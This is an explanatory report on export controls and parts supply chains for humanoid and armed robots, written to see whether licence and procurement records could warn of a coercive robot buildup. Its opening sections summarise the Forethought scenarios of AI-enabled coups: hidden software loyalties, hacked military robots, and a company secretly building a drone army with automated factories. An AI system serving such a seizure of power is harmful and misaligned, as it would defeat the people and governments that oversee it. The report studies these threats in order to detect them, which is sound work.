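# Export controls and end-use verification for humanoid and autonomous robots

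## What is a coercive buildup of robots, and what do export controls do?

An export control is a rule that forbids a company to send an item abroad, or a foreign buyer to pass it on to a third country, without a government licence. Governments apply such rules to weapons and to dual-use items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Mobile robots are dual-use. A four-legged robot that inspects a power station can also scout a trench, and it can shoot if fitted with a weapon. End-use verification is the part of export control in which officials ask who will hold the item and for what purpose, and sometimes send someone to check.

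These rules were developed around weapons and the equipment for making them. Advances in AI and robotics have raised the further question of whether robot orders, parts shipments and licence applications could warn of a coercive buildup, which means gathering robots to threaten or use force against another state, a population or a government. Export controls leave a large gap here because they apply to goods that cross a border, so licensing officials never review a robot that its maker builds and keeps at home.

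### Why robots might change how forces are built

Armies have been slow to raise and hard to hide because they need so many people. Soldiers need training, arms factories need workers, and any soldier or worker may talk or refuse to take part. The worry about robots starts from this fact, and its fullest statement is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. The report argues that today, others would notice and stop any attempt to build a private army long before it could challenge a national military.

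Forethought describes four ways someone could use military AI to seize power. In three of them, the plotter takes control of robots that a state's armed forces have already deployed, through the chain of command, loyalties hidden in the software or hacking. The other, a "rapid, secret build-out", doesn't depend on robots already being deployed. It begins when one AI project pulls far ahead of the rest and a few people gain sole access to systems that excel at weapons research. Forethought expects that such systems could put more thinking into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once AI can also do the physical work, the project can design and manufacture weapons without human staff, who would otherwise have to be recruited and might leak the plan.

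According to the report, a head of state or a senior officer could abuse procurement procedures to assemble a personal guard, and an executive of a dominant AI company could build up broad industrial power and turn it into military force when challenged. In Forethought's illustration of the second case, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government moves to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials and patrol the capital.

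In that story, the general-purpose robots build the drones that serve as weapons, but never fight themselves. Almost everything the company does before the final order is lawful and could be done openly, so it would be hard to infer the company's intentions from its output.

The scenario assumes AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025 and robots that can do most manual work. Forethought says that matching humans at all physical tasks would take significant technological progress. The scenario also assumes, mostly implicitly, that automation reaches far enough down the supply chain to keep the buildup secret. A factory without workers still needs motors, bearings, batteries and chips, and if it buys them from other firms, those firms' employees see the orders. The secrecy Forethought describes probably requires a builder that makes nearly everything itself, or one whose ordinary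 business is large enough to hide the purchases.

### Who might be arming, and against whom

A coercive buildup can take three forms, and different people are in a position to notice each.

A state may arm itself with robots against its neighbours. *From dance floor to war* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that in December 2025 the Eastern Theater Command of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) released an AI-generated montage of humanoids and four-legged robots overwhelming Taiwan's defences. Such a montage is cheap to make and is weak evidence of a plan, but it illustrates the danger. Foreign militaries and intelligence services already watch for this kind of threat.

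A government may arm against its own population or its rivals at home. One example is Forethought's head of state with a personal guard. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) reports another, a warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that swarms of AI-powered drones might one day trail every civilian. The equipment for this looks much like ordinary police equipment. *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications* (Feng, 2026) reports that the uses on display at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 ranged from patrolling industrial sites to restraining suspects.

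In this case, robots would change whether a leader's forces could refuse orders. Davidson told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that American military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law, so a president who wanted to seize power could expect little help from them. He added that current law might well allow robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief's instructions.

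The force need not be large, either. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to be on the winning side of a coup, so plotters try to convince them that everyone else has already joined. On this account, a tenth of the military can succeed if it takes the right buildings and the radio stations and the rest do nothing. Anyone watching for a robot force as big as the army would therefore be using too high a threshold.

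A private group may also build its own force, as the executive does in Forethought's scenario. This is the most speculative case, since it rests on that scenario rather than a reported attempt. Davidson's arithmetic is also less favorable to such a group. Unlike a faction of the army, a company's robots cannot pass as the army, so a private force would probably need something closer to real military superiority.

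### What armed robots can do in late 2026

Most of the evidence about ground robots under fire comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The vast majority were supply runs through the zone near the front where small attack drones have driven out ordinary vehicles. The robots also evacuate casualties, lay and clear mines, launch drones and carry out strikes. The ministry's count comes from a scheme that gives units points for each successful mission, which they can spend on equipment, so units have good reason to log every one.

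Assaults by robots alone are rarer and poorly documented. In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels described an attack by 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists two machines with automatic grenade launchers, eighteen with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight built to drive up to a position and explode. The Russian sources say their side repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, credits Russian drones with defeating it and thinks the loss will matter little, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

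Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has said that ground robots and drones took an enemy position without infantry and that the occupiers surrendered. He did not identify the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* describes a possible match, an attack north of Kharkiv with 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. However, the soldiers who later entered that position found corpses, and the press account of the fight mentioned no surrender.

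Counts of losses are no more reliable. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, while its General Staff's separate tally for the whole war stood at 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The General Staff's number is smaller even though it covers a longer period, perhaps because the two tallies count different things. An outsider who used such claims to estimate the size of a robot force could be badly wrong.

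Humanoids are much further from combat. On 3 December 2026 Chinese state television showed a man-sized humanoid from NORINCO, a state-owned arms company, crawling under obstacles, placing a dummy explosive charge and gesturing to three four-legged robots. Noude (2026), in *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots*, notes that a second sequence showed another humanoid copying the movements of a journalist in a motion-capture suit, and that no independent source has verified the company's claim that the robot can patrol by itself. People's Daily Online's earlier announcement, *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026), also stressed real-time remote control by human operators.

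Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, studies and other records, and concluded that military institutions are testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and planning for their eventual use in war. In an August 2025 paper, researchers at a PLA research university modelled two assault teams, with six robots between them, clearing a building room by room with equipment the researchers thought could exist within five to ten years. Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid in any operational PLA unit, as AsiaOne reports, and said the machines use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

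American efforts are small compared with the ambition. The US Army opened a competition in 2025 for "militarised humanoid capabilities", with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. In May 2026, the San Francisco company Foundation released footage of its Phantom humanoid loading a mortar, rather gingerly according to Duncan. The company says it holds a $24 million Pentagon contract and has tested its robots in Ukraine.

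Cost and design also count against humanoids as soldiers. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) cites average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024, short battery life and unsolved safety problems, and notes that simpler machines do many of the same jobs better. Jamming can cut the link between these simpler machines and their operators, so armies use fibre-optic cable or give the machines more autonomy.

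The robots that matter in combat today are mostly wheeled or tracked vehicles driven by people. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for ground robots. The change that Forethought fears, a force with no people who can refuse orders, has not yet happened. But intimidating civilians requires less capable robots than fighting an army. Crowds don't have jammers or attack drones, and the safety problems that keep humanoids out of homes and shops might matter less to a repressive government than to a manufacturer. Of the three cases, today's robots may be closest to useful for a government arming against its own people.

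### How an export licence works

Suppose a manufacturer receives an order from a foreign distributor for 200 four-legged robots for inspecting power stations. The manufacturer first compares the robot and its components with the control list, the official list of items that need a licence. Most entries set a performance threshold, so a robot may need a licence because a single component, such as a thermal camera, meets one. If nothing in the robot meets a threshold, the manufacturer must still consider the catch-all control, a rule that requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the buyer or the use is of concern. The manufacturer, which has an interest in making the sale, first decides whether it needs a licence, and in many transactions no official reviews that decision.

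If a licence is necessary, the manufacturer applies to the licensing authority, which is the Commerce Department in the United States, the Ministry of Commerce in China, and a national authority in each European Union member state. The application describes the goods, their quantity and value, and the distributor. Most importantly here, it also identifies the end user, who will finally hold the robots, and the end use, which is what the end user will do with them. Officials compare the names with lists of known problem buyers, may consult defence and foreign ministries, and may ask an embassy to visit the address. They then refuse the licence or grant it, often with conditions on quantity, duration or resale.

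The manufacturer cites the licence in its export declaration, and customs officers check that the two match. They open only a small share of shipments, so a false description will often go undetected. After delivery, the authority may carry out an end-use check, which is an inquiry or inspection to see whether the robots are where the buyer said they would be.

Export controls depend heavily on the end-user certificate, a statement that the buyer signs. It identifies who will hold the goods and for what purpose, and usually includes a promise not to resell or re-export them without the exporting government's consent. Some certificates also require the buyer to admit inspectors. The certificate makes a later lie easier to prove and gives the licensing authority grounds to refuse the next application. It cannot stop diversion, the transfer of goods to an undeclared user or use, because the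 buyer is usually outside the reach of the exporting country's courts.

An export license application is useful for early warning whether or not it is approved, because it records who wants how many robots, and for what stated purpose, before any are shipped.

### Robots that never cross a border

That record exists only for exports. A state that arms against its neighbours with imported robots has to get past licensing officials in the supplier countries, but a state with its own robot industry does not. The largest such industry is in China, whose manufacturers accounted for about 95 per cent of humanoid shipments in 2025, according to a BofA Global Research estimate cited by Reuters.

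A government that arms against its own people can buy robots from domestic firms, and any licensing ministry answers to that same government. If it imports them instead, its end-use certificate may be accurate. A police force that orders patrol robots can truthfully declare policing as the end use, but the certificate doesn't cover what the police do to protesters two years later.

The private builder in Forethought's scenario makes its robots in its own factories and uses them there, so it exports nothing. Even if it bought the robots abroad, it could truthfully declare factory work as their end use and later decide to use them for coercion.

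Imported parts leave some record even if every finished robot stays in the country where it was built. Few builders make every motor, gear, sensor and chip themselves, and buying them abroad creates customs entries, as well as licence applications if the parts are on a control list.

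## Which parts does a robot need, and who makes them?

Records of imported parts help an outside observer only if robots need those parts and most other machines don't. A humanoid contains many ordinary components and a few unusual ones, most of which are in its joints.

### One humanoid, taken apart

The best-documented machine is the G1, a humanoid that is 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. Unitree, a Hangzhou company that is one of the world's largest producers of legged robots, makes it. Wallstreetcn's *Hardcore Teardown of Unitree G1 Robot* (2026) reports that analysts at the broker China Post Securities took the basic version apart and put the cost of its parts at 41,600 yuan, about $6,000. The robot sells for 85,000 yuan.

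The 23 joints account for 27,500 yuan of that, or 66 per cent. The analysts assumed 1,000 yuan for each of 14 small joints and 1,500 yuan for each of nine large ones. The next most expensive part they list is the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, at 3,840 yuan (9 per cent). A depth camera costs 1,869 yuan (4 per cent). The computer, memory, battery, shell, wiring and other parts make up the remaining fifth or so.

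The joint prices are the least certain of these numbers. Unitree makes its own motors and driver boards, so the analysts found no supplier's logo on them, and the company had concealed the markings on the chips. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, asked component manufacturers instead and estimated $8,976 for the whole robot. They compare that with a price of $27,300, so they are probably describing a better-equipped version. They also find that joints are the largest expense, at 50 to 70 per cent of a humanoid's parts cost.

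McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, with actuators accounting for 40 to 60 per cent, sensors for 10 to 20 per cent, computing for 10 to 15 per cent, and the structure and battery for 5 to 10 per cent each. An actuator moves a joint and consists of a motor, a gear or screw, a position sensor and drive electronics. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) notes that actuators' share can fall to just over 30 per cent in a robot with five-fingered hands and a powerful computer, because the other parts cost more.

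A humanoid's actuator count depends mostly on its hands. Unitree's *人形智能体 AI化身* (2025), the G1's brochure, lists six joints in each leg and five in each arm, and one at the waist brings the total to 23. Wrists and hands raise it to as many as 43. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its newest hands. By comparison, the engineering firm Simplexity found 12 identical motors when it opened Unitree's Go2 robot dog. CSET's *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery* counts six or seven servo motors in an industrial arm and two to four drive motors in a wheeled mobile robot.

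Parts data could reveal a buildup of humanoids and, to a lesser extent, robot dogs. It would probably not show a buildup of wheeled ground robots like Ukraine's, which need few motors and none of a humanoid's specialised joints.

### Motors, gears and screws

A motor small enough to fit in a robot's knee spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque, which is measured in newton-metres (N·m). A gear lowers the speed and raises the torque. In the G1 joint that the analysts opened, the motor has a top speed of 3,000 to 5,000 revolutions a minute, and the gear slows it by a factor of 20.58. The joint can therefore turn at up to roughly 150 to 240 revolutions a minute, with about twenty times the motor's torque, minus losses to friction.

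The G1 uses a planetary gear, in which a central wheel drives several smaller wheels around the inside of a toothed ring. Many workshops can cut the parts on widely available machines.

A strain-wave gear, or harmonic drive, fits a much larger reduction into a small space. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible cup with teeth on its outside, pressing the cup against a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. The cup has slightly fewer teeth than the ring, and each turn of the plug rotates the cup by only the difference in teeth. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the reduction is 200 ÷ (202 − 200), or 100 to 1. The cup is hard to manufacture because it must flex constantly without cracking. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a process of about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment.

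Some robots have legs that push and pull like a piston. A motor in the leg turns a planetary roller screw, which is a threaded shaft surrounded by threaded rollers that share the load. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* finds that most humanoids have rotary joints in their arms and torso, and that those that carry heavy loads have roller screws in their legs. The G1 has no roller screws, and its arm can lift only 2 kilograms.

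Supply is most concentrated for the strain-wave gear, though estimates differ widely. The Body Problem's *Sinew* gives the Japanese group Harmonic Drive about 85 per cent of the world market, with factories in Japan, Germany and Massachusetts. The industry website Humanoid.guide (2026) gives Harmonic Drive 50 per cent and Chinese makers 42 per cent. The two sources probably define the market differently, and Chinese firms have also grown quickly. Leaderdrive, the best known of them, has roughly tripled its share of the Chinese market since 2018. It sometimes sells at a third of Harmonic Drive's price, but its gears still have a reputation for lower reliability.

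Industrial arms often use another type, the RV gear, in their heaviest joints, and Humanoid.guide puts the Japanese company Nabtesco at 65 per cent of that market. Only a few specialist companies, including SKF of Sweden, make roller screws, and lead times are long. Humanoid.guide attributes the small number of suppliers to a single grinding operation. China still imports about 90 per cent of its ball screws, which are simpler than roller screws and widely used in machine tools, and about 70 per cent of its precision actuators. Both figures are from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, as cited in The Body Problem.

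Magnets are the bottleneck for motors. Compact, powerful motors depend on permanent magnets made with the rare-earth metal neodymium. McKinsey estimates that China has about 69 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of magnet processing and refining. Elon Musk has said that a shortage of magnets affected production of Optimus. Many companies make the motors themselves, since factories already produce similar ones by the million for cars and household goods.

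Chinese companies do a growing share of the final assembly of actuators. Humanoid.guide puts China's share of module assembly at 55 per cent, and Tesla reportedly buys actuator modules for Optimus from two Chinese companies, Sanhua and Tuopu. Those companies still buy many of the modules' precision parts from Japan and Europe. In February 2026 five of Tesla's Chinese suppliers received approval to build factories in Thailand, so American customs records may soon list some Chinese-designed parts as Thai.

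### Sensors, computer and battery

Each joint needs an encoder to measure the angle of the shaft. The G1 joint the analysts opened had two, so the whole robot probably has 46. An inertial sensor in the body measures acceleration and rotation so the robot can keep its balance. McKinsey considers both moderately likely to run short, because phones, cars and aircraft use them in large numbers but not every version is fast or stable enough for a walking robot.

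Six-axis force sensors, usually in the wrist or ankle, measure how hard the robot pushes or twists in every direction. Makers have to calibrate each one carefully, and only a few firms supply them, including ATI Industrial Automation in the United States and OnRobot in Denmark. In early 2025, China relied on foreign suppliers for torque sensors and high-performance AI chips, according to Cheung (2025), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. A cheap robot can do without six-axis sensors if it has low-ratio gears like the G1's, because the controller can then estimate force from the current the motor draws.

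The G1's remaining parts are ordinary. Its lidar comes from the drone maker DJI, its camera from Intel and its main chip from Rockchip, a Chinese company. Only the more expensive version adds an Nvidia Jetson, the computer module most humanoid makers use for AI work. Shin (2026), in *A Closer Look at a 18 Million Won Chinese Humanoid Robot*, concludes that competitors could easily obtain the bought-in parts but would struggle to copy the software that controls the joints.

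Batteries come from the companies that supply electric cars, such as CATL, LG Energy Solution, Panasonic and Samsung SDI. The Go2 robot dog runs on standard cylindrical cells, as iFixit's *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog* shows. An Optimus battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours and costs about $300, roughly 0.5 per cent of that robot's parts cost, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate reported in Live in the Future's *Tesla Needs 43 Optimus Robots to Match One Model S Battery*. The G1's battery holds 0.42 kilowatt-hours, so 10,000 G1s need the same battery capacity as 42 Tesla Model S cars at 100 kilowatt-hours each.

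### How far America depends on foreign parts

The most recent study of American dependence on foreign robot parts is *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* by Bethel, Christensen and colleagues (2026), a white paper that the Computing Research Association published in October. They wrote it after the US government stopped authorising new models of foreign-made legged robots for sale. Their main finding is that American plants do not currently make the actuators that move a humanoid, or even wind the motors. Robots assembled in the United States also rely on foreign sensors and wiring, and often on foreign batteries, chips, cameras and computers. Some motor components are unavailable from domestic makers even in the small quantities a laboratory would need.

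Bethel and colleagues identify the chokepoints as motors and actuators, drives, computing, sensors, precision gears, wiring harnesses and batteries, and argue that subsidies for final assembly would therefore miss the problem. They also warn that a change of direct supplier can be misleading, because the new supplier may buy from the same places as the old one. Chinese sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in 2024 showed how quickly the supply of parts can stop.

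The paper gives no import figures for motors, and most of its authors are university roboticists asking for federal research money. Other evidence supports its general point. SVRC, a robotics research centre, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China has about 26 per cent of the world actuator market and the United States about 5 per cent. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* finds few American alternatives for screws, gears, motors and batteries.

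Some robot parts are made in the United States. Harmonic Drive makes gears in Massachusetts, and the humanoid company Figure designs its own motors and actuators and assembles its core technology in California, though the motors may be wound elsewhere. The main foreign suppliers of ordinary factory robots are American allies. According to figures the National Association of Manufacturers submitted to the government, Japan, Germany and South Korea provided almost 65 per cent of American robotics imports, and China provided 4.2 per cent. FDD's *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery* (2025) also calls China's role in American industrial robotics minor, but predicts that it will grow steeply.

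For early warning, the useful parts to watch are those with few buyers other than robot makers. The paper's list includes batteries and wiring harnesses because American robot makers buy them abroad, but car factories use far more of both.

### Which parts are distinctive enough to watch?

Robot demand is hardest to detect in sales of motors and magnets, because other industries buy them too. About 12.8 million of the 31.3 million vehicles China built in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrid cars, each with at least one large drive motor. Humanoid makers shipped nearly 18,000 machines worldwide in 2025. Drones also use small motors with similar magnets. A robot builder can hardly avoid magnets without using heavier or weaker motors, but even a large robot force would have little effect on magnet sales.

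Strain-wave gears are more promising. Their main buyers are makers of industrial arms, and China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024. At six or seven joints each, those robots have close to 2 million joints, some of which use other gears. If humanoids used a strain-wave gear in every joint, 50,000 of them with 28 joints each would need 1.4 million gears, enough to raise total demand noticeably.

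But the builder can choose another gear. Planetary gears cost up to 80 per cent less, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say many Chinese humanoid makers are switching to them. Figure holds seven patents on cycloidal gears, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. Roller screws have even fewer other buyers, but a robot whose joints all rotate doesn't need them.

Actuator modules would be the clearest evidence if builders bought them, because a compact joint strong enough for a humanoid's leg has few other uses and each robot needs a predictable number. But several of the largest builders design or make their own, so outsiders have no sales to count. *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (Stan, 2026) describes a new licence rule for robot joints, but the rule starts at 200 N·m, and the strongest joint in the G1 reaches only 120 N·m.

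Unitree grew quickly in 2025, but an observer looking for large orders of special parts or factory equipment would have seen little sign of it. 宇树科技's *招股说明书* (2026), Unitree's prospectus for its share sale, reports that the company spent 794 million yuan on materials in 2025, up from 194 million a year earlier, as its sales also rose. Half went on mechanical parts such as machined metal, castings and screws. The largest supplier received only 5.4 per cent of the total, and the prospectus identifies several suppliers only by a code letter. Unitree's production machinery had cost just 13 million yuan, because the company mostly assembles robots and sends jobs such as machining and motor winding to contractors.

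The pattern is similar for hands bought from outside suppliers. In the first nine months of 2025, Unitree bought 1,210 hands from Yinshi, its main outside supplier, enough for 605 robots with two hands each. It sold 3,551 humanoids in that time, some with hands it made itself. Robots meant to patrol or carry a fixed weapon would not need hands.

Many parts makers publish accounts. *零部件兑现收入，主机厂放量加快* (赵, 2026), a survey from the Chinese broker Huayuan Securities, tracks 226 companies in the humanoid supply chain, 218 of them listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. About 39 per cent are machinery companies and 30 per cent make cars or car parts. Humanoid shipments rose about sixfold in 2025, but robot orders were too small to show in the automotive group's revenue, which grew only 5 per cent.

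Specialists disclose more. One Chinese maker of strain-wave gears gives its 2025 share of shipments to Chinese robot makers (21.4 per cent) and its designed capacity (39,600 gears a month) in a draft listing document on the website of HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange. It is one of two Chinese companies that supply humanoid makers with such gears in volume, so its future reports could be worth reading closely. American filings are less helpful. The Body Problem examines the annual reports of six American companies in and around robotics and finds that all six disclosed relying on a single supplier for some parts, but none named the supplier or the part.

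The ranking below assumes an outside observer who can see only company accounts and trade statistics. The order of the first three is a judgement, since an observer tracking all three would still miss a builder that copied the G1's design and made its own joints.

| Rank | Part | Who else uses it | Can a builder avoid buying it? | Do its makers publish sales? | How much robot output it would reveal |
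|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete joint actuators | Some industrial arms | Yes, by making them in-house, as Unitree does | Partly; often mixed with car parts | Much, for builders that buy them; nothing for the rest |
| 2 | Planetary roller screws | A few high-load industrial machines | Yes, with rotary joints | Seldom as a separate item | Much, for humanoids that carry heavy loads |
| 3 | Strain-wave gears | Industrial arms | Yes, with planetary or cycloidal gears | Yes, some give capacity and market share | A moderate amount, once orders reach tens of thousands of robots |
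| 4 | Robot hands | Research, prosthetics | Yes, for patrol or fixed weapons | Seldom; a buyer's filing may show them | Some, for robots that handle objects |
| 5 | Six-axis force sensors | Industrial arms, laboratories | Yes, by estimating force from motor current | Seldom | Some, mainly for expensive models |
| 6 | Motors and rare-earth magnets | Cars, drones, wind turbines | Magnets hardly at all; motors by winding their own | Yes, in accounts and trade statistics | Little; car demand is far larger |
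| 7 | Encoders and inertial sensors | Machine tools, cars, phones, drones | Only by switching supplier | Yes, but not by use | Little |
| 8 | Lidar and cameras | Cars, drones, warehouse vehicles | Partly; many models can substitute | Yes, but not always by use | Little |
| 9 | Onboard computers | Industrial equipment, drones, consumer devices | Only by switching chip | Yes, but not by use | Very little |
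| 10 | Batteries | Cars, power tools, energy storage | Only by switching supplier | Yes, but not by use | Almost nothing |

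## Which robots and parts do the international, American and European rules cover?

Western governments write most of their control lists together, in informal groups called export control regimes, and then copy the entries into national law. The only robots on these shared lists are machines for unusual places such as munitions plants and nuclear facilities. The lists do not cover ordinary humanoids or robot dogs, or the joint actuators, roller screws and strain-wave gears that would be the best indicators of robot output. Licensing officials in Europe and America therefore usually learn of a robot sale only when something about the buyer draws their attention.

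### Where the lists come from

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the export control regime that matters most for robots. It began in 1996 and has 42 member states, which maintain a list of munitions and a list of dual-use items. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and each government decides for itself which exports to license.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change its lists by consensus. Russia is a member, so agreeing on new entries has been hard since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and several governments have put new technologies on national lists instead. An entry for humanoids would need Russia's consent and would not bind China, which makes most humanoids but is not a member.

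The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, and its control list does not include ground robots. Its 35 members apply the strictest controls to aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and lighter controls to smaller drones with the same range. They also control gyroscopes and accelerometers accurate enough to guide a missile.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes China, lists robots because some steps in making a nuclear weapon are too dangerous for people. Its entry covers robots that handle high explosives or withstand intense radiation.

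None of these regimes lists the motors or gears that move a robot's joints. The closest entry is probably Wassenaar's for precision bearings, but it covers only those made of monel (a nickel alloy) or beryllium, which a humanoid doesn't need.

### The robot entries

The EU and UK lists use the same numbers for their entries, and the American list follows the same scheme. Entry 2B007 covers robots with any one of these properties, along with controllers and grippers made for them:

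- a design that meets safety standards for "potentially explosive munitions environments"
- resistance to a total radiation dose above 5,000 gray, roughly a thousand times the dose that kills a person
- a design for operating above 30,000 metres, well over twice the height at which airliners fly

Entry 2B207, taken from the nuclear suppliers' list, also covers robots "specially designed to comply with national safety standards applicable to handling high explosives" and their control units.

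The phrase "specially designed" means that the entries depend on what the maker built the robot for. If a bomb squad buys a standard humanoid and uses it to carry explosives, the robot still falls outside both entries.

The lists also define "robot" in a way that suits factories, as a programmable mechanism with at least three servo-driven movements that can position materials, parts or tools in three dimensions. This excludes mechanisms that work only under direct manual or remote control. An industrial arm meets the definition, and so does a programmable humanoid with arms. A robot dog without an arm may not, because it doesn't position materials, parts or tools.

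Until the late 2010s, entry 2B007 also covered robots that could analyse a scene in three dimensions in real time and change their programs to match. Wassenaar members deleted that paragraph, presumably because the ability had become common in industry. If they restored it, it would cover almost any humanoid with a depth camera, but also many new factory arms.

### Weapons, drones and sensors

The munitions list covers ground vehicles specially designed or modified for military use, and it has a separate entry for robots designed for military use. A European company would therefore need an arms export licence to sell armed ground robots like those Ukraine uses. It would probably also need one to sell a humanoid like NORINCO's. The same applies to a commercial robot dog modified to carry a gun.

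The main entry for civilian drones is 9A012. It covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight and stay up for an hour or more, or for 30 minutes to an hour if they can take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour.

Sensors are the likeliest reason for an otherwise ordinary ground robot to need a licence:

- **Thermal cameras (6A003).** The lists cover most cameras built around an infrared detector array, but exempt many that produce no more than nine images a second. A slow camera can find a warm body, but it is poor at following a moving one.
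- **Lidar (6A008).** The entry covers lidar for spacecraft, lidar for mapping shallow seabeds from the air, and certain lidar with an angular resolution finer than 20 microradians, about a thousandth of a degree. The lidar on a humanoid is far coarser.
- **Inertial sensors (7A002 and 7A003).** One threshold covers navigation systems whose position error grows by no more than 0.8 nautical miles (1.5 kilometres) an hour without satellite signals or other outside help. A walking robot needs an inertial sensor only to keep its balance, so a much cheaper one will do.

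A police force could buy a robot dog that needs no licence and order the thermal camera separately. The licensing authority would then receive an application for a camera that might not mention the robot.

### The American rules

The main American rules on dual-use exports are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. They apply to goods in the United States, wherever they were made, and to American goods abroad. They also apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran.

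Unitree's better-equipped G1, which costs $27,300, would have to contain about $6,800 of controlled American parts for the general 25 per cent rule to apply. Its Nvidia computer module costs much less than that. American export controls mostly don't apply when a Chinese humanoid is shipped from China to a third country.

The American list contains the shared entries and some national ones. One national entry, 2B997, covers other robots that use sensor data to change their programs in real time, as most modern humanoids do. Exporters need a licence for these robots for only a few destinations, including Iran and North Korea. For Russia and Belarus, they need a licence for everything on the list and for many ordinary industrial goods that the regulations identify by customs code.

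Other American rules depend on the buyer. The military end-user rule covers China, Russia and a few other countries. It counts national police and intelligence services as military users, which matters when a government arms against its own people. For China, however, the rule applies only to specified items, so a robot dog with ordinary sensors would probably fall outside it. The Bureau can also write to a company and require a licence for sales to a particular buyer.

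The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that American exporters need a licence to supply, usually even with goods that are not otherwise controlled. A robot maker on the list would lose legal access to American chips and sensors unless the exporter obtained a licence. A company can get around the list by setting up a subsidiary under another name.

In September 2025 the Bureau tried to fix this with an affiliates rule, which automatically extended the Entity List and the Military End-User List to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). Under the rule, an American sensor maker would need a licence to supply an unlisted robot company if a listed one owned 60 per cent of it.

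The rule was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks with China, the White House announced a one-year suspension, which began on 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moves the end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Until then, an exporter has to check whether a buyer is itself on a list, but majority ownership by a listed company does not by itself trigger the licence requirement.

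The American rules for drones have loosened. Since January 2026 the Bureau has let companies export civilian drones that fly for less than an hour to most Wassenaar members without a licence. Previously, they could do this mainly for Australia, Britain and Canada. Warner Norcross + Judd's *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs* (2026) reports that the change also made a licence exception available for long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers going to close partners. The exception does not cover drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

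Licensing officials will therefore see fewer applications for the kinds of drone that also have military uses. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for helping allied buyers, but it shows that governments consider trade as well as security when they set these thresholds, and that doing so can mean losing records useful for early warning.

### The European catch-all

The EU's rules are in Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in every member state. Its first annex lists the controlled goods. Article 4 is a catch-all control on unlisted goods that are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority has told it about such a use. An exporter that already knows of one must inform the authority, which then decides whether to require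 a licence.

"Military end use" here means only building an item into military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment. Mounting a machine gun on a robot dog falls under the first. If an army bought the same dog without a weapon to patrol a base, that would not, on a plain reading, be a military end use, even in a country under embargo.

Britain closed some of this gap in 2022. Its government can now require a licence for unlisted goods going to the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country, and it extended its military end-use control to China. The new power applies only when the government knows about the sale and informs the exporter.

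European law does less to restrict exports that ordinary police could use for repression. Article 5 of the EU regulation covers unlisted surveillance technology that could serve internal repression, but only tools for covertly collecting data from information and telecommunications systems. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that openly blocks a street.

Article 9 may be more useful because it lets a member state require licences for unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights, without the agreement of other members. A country worried about police robots could add them to its own list, but an exporter might then ship them from a neighbouring state unless other governments applied the same control.

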